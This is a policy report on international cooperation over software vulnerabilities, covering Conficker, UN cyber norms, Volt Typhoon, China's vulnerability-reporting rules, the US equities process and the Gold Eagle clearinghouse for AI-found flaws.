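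For this to work, the defenders had to close every address, including some ending in .cn, which China's registry CNNIC controls. The defenders were an informal group of people from Microsoft, security firms, universities, domain registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. Because CNNIC has close ties to the Chinese government, they prepared their request carefully, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a local holiday was over. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that China even seized addresses that already had owners, without checking who the owners were, which most countries could not have done without an outcry. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February 2009, it named CNNIC among the main contributors.

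Most members pooled their sinkhole records at Georgia Tech, under agreements about who could use them. They regarded the American university as neutral, but they were thinking mainly of rivalry between companies, and a Chinese official would probably have disagreed. China kept its own sinkhole, and attempts to share data between the two countries became a point of conflict. This is understandable, because a record of infected machines helps owners clean them but can also help an attacker find vulnerable ministries and factories. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 people for its history, but none came from a Chinese organisation, so the history does not include Beijing's reasons.

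The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 national domains. The group had less than three weeks to bring in the registries that ran those domains. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, reports that some registries refused to block anything without a court order, and that even one day's delay could hinder the response because there was a new list every day. Some of the contact details ICANN held were wrong. Nearly all the registries cooperated in the end, and 1 April passed quietly. In March, however, the group had missed a few addresses, and the author had managed to upgrade many of the infected machines.

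National CERTs played a small part in this work. China's contribution came through a domain registry. Staff from US-CERT, then the American national team, joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March, and one member described the US government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Police agencies from several countries followed the discussion but did not formally contribute. Several members still wanted Washington to stay in a supporting role, because they thought American leadership would have politicised the work with other countries. China's quick answer is some evidence for their view, though one favourable reply to a group of engineers can't show how Beijing would have treated the same request from the State Department.

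Blocking addresses was also easier than removing the worm. About a hundred registries could block addresses by following a list, but removing the worm meant reaching millions of owners, and members spoke of "absolute failure" at that task. In October 2009, a year after Microsoft released the patch, about seven million machines were still infected. Cooperation between the two countries did not make anyone install the patch, and it would not have made the two power companies update their gateways faster.

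The group's members were volunteers with other jobs, and they were tired by the spring. One said the community would have found a way to handle two such threats at once, but another said there was "no chance". By late March at least 300 people were on the main mailing list, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it too. AI-found flaws arrive in the thousands. An informal network of people who know each other could perhaps handle the most urgent few, but handling the rest would require paid staff and new members whom nobody could vouch for.

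### The link between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 the United States and Russia tried to make such contact official. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* announced that US-CERT and its Russian counterpart would regularly exchange technical information about malicious software that appeared to come from each other's territory. For serious incidents, the two governments would send formal questions through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed around the clock and had handled messages about missiles since the 1980s. In a crisis, the American cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council would talk over a secure telephone line.

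Of the three measures, only the exchange between CERTs was for everyday work. It covered indicators, and the announcement did not mention unpatched flaws. A joint working group first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*, the two sides discussed how to carry out the measures and agreed to meet regularly.

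Four months later Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended the presidential commission that the group was part of. It is unclear what happened to the exchange between the CERTs.

The channel for formal questions survived. On 31 October 2016, just before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering. Press reports described a "red phone", but *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) says the message probably went by email. Officials said the administration had never used the cyber line before, The Independent reported. A Russian commentary in The Jakarta Post (2019) describes "a vibrant dialogue on cyberissues" under Obama, meetings of experts, and more than one use of the channel. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the Russian one also covers the two years after Obama left office,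 and experts could have met without using the line.

Still, by the American account, Washington sent nothing for more than three years over a line meant for incidents of national concern, and its first message was a warning. A government can keep such a line open through very bad relations because it takes almost no effort to maintain when nobody uses it. Exchanging indicators, by contrast, takes daily work by people who believe they get something back. The line's survival is therefore weak evidence of whether such exchanges could survive.

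### When sanctions reach the responders

A response team had long been able to belong to FIRST even if its government was at odds with those of other members. In 2019 US export law affected FIRST's own membership. The US government put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on its Entity List with effect from 16 May, according to a notice from Berkeley Lab. The list restricts the goods and technology that others may supply to listed companies. In September FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, suspended Huawei's membership.

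FIRST was reluctant to suspend Huawei. In a statement that FierceTelecom quoted, it regretted "ending up in a position where we had to suspend Huawei's membership" after long consultation, and said it would work with Huawei and the US Commerce Department to resolve the problem. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders. TechNode warned that the suspension could put large numbers of Huawei's users, many of whom live outside China, at risk because FIRST's members share information about threats.

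Huawei's suspension from FIRST followed from a legal list and did not apply to Chinese teams in general. CNCERT/CC, China's national CERT, remained a member. But Huawei's own team matters most when a Huawei product has a vulnerability, because a national CERT cannot write the patch.

On 28 March 2022, about a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that FIRST had temporarily suspended the membership of its industrial systems team. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) argued that the decision hurt the whole industry "by calling into question the fundamental principle of trust". Kaspersky had a commercial interest in making this argument, but it had also taken part in earlier joint work. It had belonged to the Conficker Working Group and, by Piscitello's account, had helped pay for the early address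 registrations.

Engineers can often cooperate on incident response without asking a diplomat first, as the Chinese registry's quick answer in 2009 and the Y2K work during the Kosovo war show. But the suspensions show that this cooperation is not above politics. FIRST plainly wanted to continue it, but had to obey export law. A joint remediation scheme that relied on such a forum would have the same weakness unless the governments concerned exempted it from their sanctions beforehand.

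### Whom a CERT answers to

A foreign team that sends CNCERT/CC the details of an unpatched flaw must also assume that other parts of the Chinese state could see them. CNCERT/CC officially describes itself as non-governmental and non-profit, but since 2018 it has belonged to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees censorship of the Chinese internet. It has also developed tools for the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

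A Chinese engineer has similar grounds for doubt. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and wrote its guide for software suppliers with the NSA, which spies on foreign networks. The Australian and British national teams are each part of their country's signals intelligence agency. Russia's national centre for computer incidents belongs to the FSB, the domestic security service. These arrangements are practical because the people who understand attacks best often work in intelligence. States have agreed at the United Nations not to use CERTs to carry out attacks, but a team can keep to that agreement and still pass the reports it receives to intelligence colleagues.

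How much this matters depends on what the team is asked to do. When the Osaka bank's fake login page disappears, anyone with a browser can see that CNCERT/CC's request worked. The Conficker group could check from abroad whether the worm's author still controlled an address ending in .cn. Neither case required trust in the Chinese state's motives, because the result was visible. A state that shares an unpatched flaw has no similar way to check the recipient's promise to use it only for defence. If a power station were attacked during the embargo, the sender would not know whether the recipient had leaked the flaw, used it, or had nothing to do with the attack, since a third party might have found the flaw independently.

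A foreign team can therefore reasonably trust a CERT that answers to a security or censorship body with takedown requests, most indicators, and advisories that are about to become public. Simultaneous notice would fit within those limits. For early notice, the sender would need protection that the CERT cannot provide by itself, such as a patch so close to release that an attacker would have little time to use the flaw.

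## What do the UN norms ask of states, and have states kept them?

Governments can promise each other more than their national CERTs can, and they have made several relevant promises at the United Nations. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. The norms cover attacks on power stations, requests for help and the reporting of vulnerabilities. They are voluntary, and the United States and China have since accused each other of preparing to disrupt the systems that the norms are meant to protect.

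### How 20 states came to agree

The UN has discussed cyber security since 1998, for many years mainly through small groups of government experts. The group that wrote the norms met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Grigsby (2015) points out in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the US government had already been promoting several of the norms. China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed their own code of conduct, which the group only "noted".

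The General Assembly then called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by the report. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by a group from 25 states that again included the three rivals, explains what each norm was meant to require. Both groups wrote that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law allows. A state that believes its hacking is lawful can therefore claim to have kept the norms.

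### Power stations, requests for help and response teams

Under the UN norms, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs the services it provides to the public. Each state decides which of its own systems are critical. The 2021 group gave energy, water, health care, finance and elections as examples, and encouraged states to put their own cyber operations under review and oversight.

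Suppose Chinese hackers used the flaw in the shared encryption library to shut down the Ohio power company. Outside an armed conflict, that would be hard to reconcile with the norm. The norm does not clearly cover hackers who only break into the company's gateways and wait, because they would not have damaged anything or interrupted service. The company's engineers would still have good reason to treat the break-in as an emergency.

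States should also protect their own infrastructure. In 2021, United Nations experts left the technical and legal measures to each government but encouraged steps to keep products secure throughout their lifecycle. Those steps would include replacing the old firmware in the substations, though the experts set no deadline for patching.

A state should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious activity hits another state's critical infrastructure, and to requests to stop such activity coming from its own territory. The 2021 group expected a government to offer whatever help is reasonably available, without guaranteeing a result. It suggested standard forms in which the recipient would acknowledge a request and say what help it could give and when. China's quick blocking of Conficker's .cn addresses in 2009, six years before the norms, is the kind of response the group had in mind.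 But this norm applies only once there is malicious activity. A government that has merely found a dangerous flaw in a rival's power grid may report it without being asked, but this norm doesn't require it to.

The experts also agreed that states should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. In 2021 they added a warning against politicising these teams and suggested that governments publicly pledge not to misuse them. They did not require states to keep the teams separate from their intelligence services.

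### What states promised about vulnerabilities

The tenth norm, known as 13(j), is the closest to joint fixing of vulnerabilities. Under it, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share information on available remedies. ICT (information and communications technologies) is the UN's term for computers, networks and their software.

The norm's wording is weak in two places. It lets a government encourage researchers to report flaws while its own hackers keep secret the ones they find. It also asks states to share information on "available remedies", which most naturally means patches and workarounds that already exist. On this reading, the norm supports simultaneous notice but not early notice.

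The more detailed 2021 explanation calls for flaws to be dealt with quickly and recommends coordinated disclosure, legal protection for researchers and limits on the commercial sale of vulnerabilities. It also suggests that states adopt impartial rules "to guide decision-making on the handling of ICT vulnerabilities". An equities process, in which a government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, could satisfy that suggestion. The explanation does not specify how often the decision should favour disclosure, or whether the maker or the government should be told of a flaw first. It also calls for disclosure procedures to be consistent with domestic law, so a national rule that sends reports to the state would not obviously breach the norm.

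Under the norm on supply chains, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of products and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and "harmful hidden functions", such as a backdoor that a manufacturer builds into a router. In 2021 the experts said states "can consider" a stricter step, a domestic ban on exploiting vulnerabilities that may compromise systems, including critical infrastructure. If it applied to intelligence agencies, such a ban would remove much of the reason for keeping flaws secret, but it is optional, and the experts did not say whether it should cover those agencies.

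The 2015 report also lists confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to reduce suspicion. One is that states could voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities. Another is that they should try to make it easier to cooperate on vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure that "transcend national borders". The shared encryption library fits that description well. This second measure is probably the nearest the 2015 group came to endorsing joint fixing, although the group named no procedure for it.

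### A contact directory and a permanent forum

Another measure proposed in 2015 was a directory of officials whom other governments could contact about a serious incident. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) dates its launch to 9 May 2024. Governments name diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN secretariat sends them a test message every six months to see whether they answer. In March 2025, states practised using the directory in a four-day simulation.

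A Chinese official could use the UN's directory of contacts to find the right American to call about a flaw, but the two would have no agreed rules on how much to say or what the US government could do with the information. Some states had not named a contact by July 2025. The UN has drafted a template for messages, but states want it to remain optional so that paperwork does not delay an urgent call.

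In July 2026 Russia complained that governments accusing it of cyberattacks had never used the directory to present their evidence. Germany replied that it had told Moscow through direct bilateral channels that the attacks were unacceptable. France said it had exhausted the appropriate channels before blaming Russia's FSB for more than ten years of attacks. Governments that already have a working embassy contact may see little reason to use the directory, so a lack of calls is weak evidence that the directory is useless or that the accusations are false.

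The 2025 report came from a working group open to all UN members, who adopted it by consensus on 11 July. They reaffirmed the 11 norms and noted the growing market in intrusion tools and vulnerabilities, but added that such tools "could be used in a manner consistent with international law". The report's chapter on norms again discusses infrastructure, requests for help and supply chains, but it does not expand on the norm about reporting vulnerabilities, even though the market had made that norm more pressing.

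Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the decision to set up a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, among the group's major results. The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes a five-year cycle of yearly plenaries and smaller working groups, ending in a review conference. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. One of its two thematic groups will deal with specific security problems and the other with helping states build their defences. Both groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

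Delegates spent part of the July session arguing about who should choose these groups' topics and leaders. China insisted that either every topic should need consensus or any country should be free to raise what it liked. Delegates also disagreed about outside organisations. States blocked 50 of the 92 that applied to attend, and did not have to give reasons. The applicants included network operators and incident responders. If the Mechanism ever discussed how to fix shared software, some of the people who do that work might not be allowed into the plenary.

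### What delegates said about AI

In the 2025 report, states had already noted that AI models make malicious activity easier for less skilled attackers, and that AI could create both vulnerabilities and security solutions. By July 2026 their discussion had become more specific. The machine transcripts in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) record Italy warning that AI finds flaws and writes exploits too fast for traditional methods of response. The transcript of the next morning's meeting shows Germany describing the strain on maintainers of open-source software and the need to rethink which systems to patch first. France worried about a divide between countries with access to the most capable models and those without it. Chinese and Russian companies, for example, do not have access to Mythos.

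Türkiye made the most practical suggestions. It proposed that states share assessments of AI-related threats, exchange information on incidents involving AI, and write voluntary norms for developing and using the most capable models. It also proposed that they consider who should have access to the most sensitive abilities and keep this work consistent with other talks on AI. Sharing information on incidents would help after an attack, but Türkiye did not propose that states tell each other about unpatched flaws.

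China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs prepared a paper for the session, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which calls for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models and for international rules that keep pace with technology. It opposes technological monopolies and says each country should be free to choose its own AI products. It also says no country should sabotage another's critical infrastructure. Washington could accept that point, since its delegate told the same session much the same thing. But the paper does not say how a government should handle a flaw that its own AI has found.

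Estonia and New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to leave general AI rules to other forums and consider only how AI affects cyber security. Fixing AI-found flaws would fit within that limit, but any agreement on it would need a consensus that includes the United States, China and Russia, which disagree about whether the Mechanism should write new rules.

### A treaty, or the norms that exist

Russia wants a legally binding treaty. In *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in an informal meeting before the session, calls progress towards binding obligations the Mechanism's most important function. It argues that new rules could protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software. Cuba, which also supports a treaty, told the plenary that current law has significant gaps.

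The United States opposes a treaty. Its delegate said one was "impossible" as long as some members were attacking others, and that states should apply the 11 norms they already have. Many European and Pacific states also give priority to applying the existing norms. The 2021 and 2025 reports accommodate both sides by saying that states might develop binding obligations in future, "if appropriate".

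Supporters of a treaty rightly point out that a state can stockpile vulnerabilities for years without clearly breaking a norm. A treaty could state whether that is allowed. Opponents can answer that a ban would be almost impossible to check, because an unreported flaw may exist only as a few lines in an analyst's notes. They can add that a government that cheats on a voluntary promise could cheat on a treaty too, while states that complied would have given up their own stockpiles.

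Russia's own conduct also makes its proposal harder for other states to accept. In the *EU Statement*, from its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU accused Russian security services of hiring private companies for vulnerability research and malware development. Russia rejected the accusations made at the session as fabricated, citing a UN principle, repeated in the 2021 report, that accusations against states should be substantiated. States have not agreed how much evidence is enough or who should judge it.

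### Attacks on infrastructure since the norms

At the July session, Britain blamed Russian intelligence for a failed attack on Poland's energy system that could have cut off electricity to up to 500,000 people in winter. If Britain is right, the attack was a fairly clear breach of the infrastructure norm.

Iran accused the United States and Israel of launching more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure, including banks, fuel distribution and industrial control systems, during the fighting of February 2026. Israel answered that its military operations had followed the law of armed conflict, and accused Iran of attacking hospitals. The American delegate, who did not deny the accusation, was "glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing". The norm's clause about international law matters a great deal in wartime, because one government may call an attack on a fuel network a war crime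 while another calls the network a lawful target, and the norm gives them no way to settle the dispute.

The United States and China are not at war, so the accusations between them are a cleaner test.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries published a fuller account. They had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

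The hackers often entered through flaws in firewalls, routers and remote-access equipment. They then stole passwords and used the administrative tools already installed on the computers, so there was little malware for a virus scanner to find. At one water utility they moved between servers for nine months and reached one next to the equipment that ran the plant. They also hid their traffic behind hundreds of old home and office routers, mostly Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The FBI removed the malware from those routers under a court order, but the owners still had to replace them because there was no patch.

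The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war. Water utilities hold few secrets worth years of spying, and the hackers' behaviour did not look like ordinary espionage. This reasoning is strong but indirect, since the agencies did not report that the group had cut off power or water.

China denied involvement, and its foreign ministry called the accusations disinformation. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win money from Congress. It pointed to an overlap between the American technical evidence and a security company's report on the gang. It later added that leaked CIA software could plant foreign-language text in code to mislead investigators. The overlap is weak evidence,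 because unrelated hackers often use the same rented or hijacked machines. The leaked software could be used to plant false evidence, but the centre did not show that anyone had done so here. A ransomware gang would also be unlikely to stay in a water utility's network for years without demanding money.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions. The Americans present took the officials' remarks to link the hacking to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous, and Beijing has not repeated them in public.

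If the American account is right, China had prepared to do what the infrastructure norm forbids but had not yet done it. It also relied on the kind of unpatched equipment that joint remediation would try to fix. A Chinese agency that wants to keep such access has reason to hope American utilities patch slowly.

### What China says the NSA did

China's accusations follow a similar pattern. In September 2022 the virus response centre and Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They said they had found 41 types of hacking tools, many of them matching NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017. They also said the hackers mostly worked during American office hours, took American public holidays off, and used two zero-days in the Solaris operating system to take over computers in other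 countries and attack from there.

The investigators published more technical detail than Beijing usually does, but anyone could have reused the tools after they leaked, and a careful impostor could have copied the working hours. The accusation is still plausible, because the NSA's job is to spy on foreign networks, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden described its hacking of Huawei. But spying on a military research university would not clearly break any of the 11 norms, which do not ban espionage.

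In October 2025 China made an accusation closer to the American complaint about Volt Typhoon. Its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that banks, phone networks and power grids depend on. The ministry said the NSA first used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees' phones in 2022, then used 42 hacking tools against the centre's network in 2023 and 2024. According to the ministry, the NSA also tried to reach the high-precision timing system, which it could have disrupted later. CNCERT/CC published a technical analysis that compared some of the tools with leaked NSA software.

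The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation, and American officials responded by calling China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US networks. Outside researchers could not examine the centre's computers, so the accusation rests largely on statements from a Chinese intelligence ministry and a CERT that reports to the government. The Volt Typhoon findings have somewhat better support because Microsoft and several governments contributed, although all those governments are American allies.

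National CERTs have also taken part in the accusations. CISA helped to accuse China, and CNCERT/CC helped to accuse the United States, each using evidence from its own work. An engineer at either agency who calls the other about a flaw is now dealing with an organisation that has publicly accused the engineer's government of sabotage.

### A promise between two presidents

The United States and China have also made a much narrower promise. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The two presidents also set up regular talks on cybercrime, with a hotline, and welcomed the new UN norms.

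The United States had used threats to pressure China before the summit. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit US officials made it known that they were considering sanctions. China had always denied stealing trade secrets for its companies, so Xi could make the promise without admitting anything.

Intrusions did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It had seen more than 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Most of the victims were in the United States, but the figures also cover other countries and break-ins with no commercial purpose.

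Much of the fall came too early for the agreement to have caused it. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. It cited Xi's reorganisation of the military, which brought scattered hacking units under tighter control, and the embarrassment of public exposure and criminal charges. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would have lowered FireEye's count even if the number of break-ins had stayed the same. CrowdStrike, another American security company, said Chinese hackers had tried to break into technology and drug companies within weeks of the summit.

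The promise may still have helped to keep the numbers low for a while. Xi had given his word publicly, the United States could threaten sanctions, and private companies were watching for violations. But in November 2018 a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The following month the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against at least 45 technology companies and other targets, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the threat of further penalties had less force because the United States was already imposing tariffs for other reasons.

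The record gives some support for preferring a narrow deal to a broad norm. American companies could at least detect some of the theft Xi had promised to stop, and Washington had a penalty ready. A promise to report every serious flaw would be much harder to police, because a flaw a government keeps to itself leaves no trace on anyone else's network until someone uses it.

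## Who sees a vulnerability report before the fix is out?

A government can also learn of flaws that other people found. Some countries require researchers and software makers to tell the state about a flaw before a patch exists. China has the broadest such rule. The United States relies mostly on voluntary reports, and since September 2026 the European Union has collected reports of flaws that attackers are already using. These rules affect how early a spy agency can learn of a flaw and what Chinese and American engineers may lawfully tell each other.

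### China's two-day rule

If a researcher at a company in Hangzhou had found the certificate flaw in the encryption library that the two power companies share, they would have had to follow rules that three Chinese agencies issued on 12 July 2021 and that took effect on 1 September. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) lists the rules' stated aims as timely patching, reasonable publication and help for users. According to the lawyers Duan and Xie, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has overall charge of it.

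A maker that learns of a flaw must check it. If the flaw is in another company's component, the maker must also tell that supplier at once, as the law firm Garrigues explains. The maker must report the flaw within two days to a platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is too little time to write and test most patches. OpenSSL's maintainers, for example, needed 43 days for the signed-message flaw. The ministry will therefore often know about a flaw weeks before the people who run the software do.

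It is less clear whether the researcher in Hangzhou has the same duty, because someone else makes the library. Garrigues lists the two-day report among the duties of suppliers. A legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, applies it to network operators. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, says that companies must report flaws in products they use as well as products they make, and that the duty seems to extend to researchers who find flaws in other companies' code. A cautious Chinese company will probably report everything, particularly after what happened to Alibaba in 2021.

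The rules also bar anyone from releasing details before a patch exists without consulting the maker and the authorities, and from publishing exploit code or exaggerating how serious a flaw is. During major national events, publication needs the consent of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The researcher may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker, so the researcher could send them to the library's maintainers in Germany, but not to CISA or the power company in Ohio.

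China's foreign ministry emphasises that exception. A spokesperson said the rules "explicitly support" giving information directly to makers, including foreign ones, and aim to prevent leaks and unauthorised disclosure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Much of this is ordinary coordinated disclosure, but it is unusual for a ministry to get a copy of the report.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, shows China's 2021 *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* as still in force and lists no amendments to them. Amendments to China's broader Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, but Chambers still gives the reporting deadline as two days.

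### From the industry ministry to the spies

MIIT's platform does not publish the flaws it receives. The 2021 rules require it to pass them to CNCERT/CC and to a centre at the Ministry of Public Security. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and gives data from it to partner organisations, which are supposed to build the information into security products. Cary and Del Rosso found the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) on the list of partners. They also found TopSec, a military contractor that they connect to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

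*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes the Ministry of State Security (MSS) as conducting most of China's cyber-espionage abroad. A flaw reported to the industry ministry can therefore reach China's main spy agency in two steps without anyone breaking a rule.

The MSS also has its own database, to which 151 Chinese security companies supplied vulnerabilities in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. Companies in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for all the companies and found that they must submit at least 1,955 flaws a year to keep their status. Nobody outside China has counted how many they actually send. Of 103 companies on the membership lists of MIIT's databases, 48 also supply the MSS.

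There is good evidence that the MSS can see these reports, but weaker evidence of what it does with them. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the MSS database tended to publish the most serious flaws late, as it might if the ministry's hackers were using them first. The MSS then removed the historical data from its website. In 2022 Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. None of these studies traces a particular flaw from a report made under the two-day deadline to a Chinese attack.

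Hacking contests raise similar suspicions. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign competitions, where they had been winning large prizes for finding flaws that the products' makers then fixed. The head of Qihoo 360 said such flaws "should stay in China". A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, replaced the foreign ones. Documents leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, led one researcher quoted by Insurance Journal to call the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the Ministry of Public Security. Lawfare reports that i-Soon's staff believed exploits from the contest reached contractors through provincial security agencies. The staff worked in the industry and may well have been right, but their beliefs in leaked chat logs aren't proof. China rejects US charges that i-Soon employees hacked for its intelligence agencies.

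The rules may also have made it harder for makers to learn of flaws in their own products. CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year, but in 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry did not tell at least some makers about reported flaws, because makers who were told would have issued patches and the flaws would have appeared in the database. One anonymous foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry said it got no reports from other researchers in return. This is only one company's account, and bureaucratic confusion could explain part of the drop in published flaws. Chinese firms have not stopped disclosing flaws, and Mosk found no sign that they disclosed less after the launch of Glasswing.

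China's system could also help its defenders. If security companies can read the vulnerability reports MIIT receives, they can program their products to recognise an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies can read them, but they think this access would give China a significant advantage over the United States, where security companies often learn of a flaw only when it is given a CVE number or hackers attack a customer. MIIT also has a team that helps the makers of mobile apps fix their code. So the system's stated purpose is credible, even if the MSS benefits too.

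### What American agencies do with the flaws they find

An American researcher who finds the certificate flaw has no general duty to tell the government. But US agencies also find and buy flaws themselves, and they use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to report. The White House published the current charter for this process in November 2017. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) called this a long-needed step away from secrecy.

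If an NSA analyst finds the certificate flaw, and it is new and not publicly known, the agency submits it to a secretariat, also at the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake in it. If they disagree about what to do, a review board discusses the case. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, which may want to use the flaw, and the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, which worry more about American companies that run the software. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the software's maker should normally hear within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the case every year.

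The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It also has a large exception, because agreements with foreign partners or private companies can keep a flaw out of the normal process. An agency that buys an exploit, for example, may have promised the seller never to report it. Outsiders don't know how often this happens.

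The government has published very few figures. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but gave no totals. According to a report for the 2023 fiscal year, agencies disclosed 39 flaws, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision. The report did not give the number they kept. The researcher Jason Healey estimated in 2016 that the NSA held only dozens of flaws, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). Healey had expected hundreds and had "moderate confidence" in the lower figure, which he based on interviews, budgets and public documents.

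All these numbers predate Mythos. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) had already criticised the process for lacking accountability and transparency. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argued that AI-found flaws now make changes necessary. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so this criticism comes partly from a former insider. A board that discusses flaws one at a time might manage a few dozen a year, but not the thousands that a single AI model can report in a month.

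### Gold Eagle

The US government now also collects flaws found by other people. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury leads it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon.

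Reports reach the Gold Eagle clearinghouse through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that the CERT Coordination Center already used. Anyone can submit one, even anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Software removes duplicates and ranks the rest, and analysts at the Coordination Center then decide which reports to take to the product's maker. The clearinghouse also looks for flaws itself, so it is close to a pooled search within one country. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* quotes a senior official as saying that it will use commercial models, including Mythos.

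It is hard to say who belongs to Gold Eagle because the White House named the agencies but no companies. In Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the national cyber director said developers of open-source models were taking part but did not name them. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that Anthropic agreed in June to join. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says that an association of water utilities also takes part and that its members can apply to join directly. The Ohio power company might therefore hear about a flaw before the patch comes out, though the government has not said how much members learn or when.

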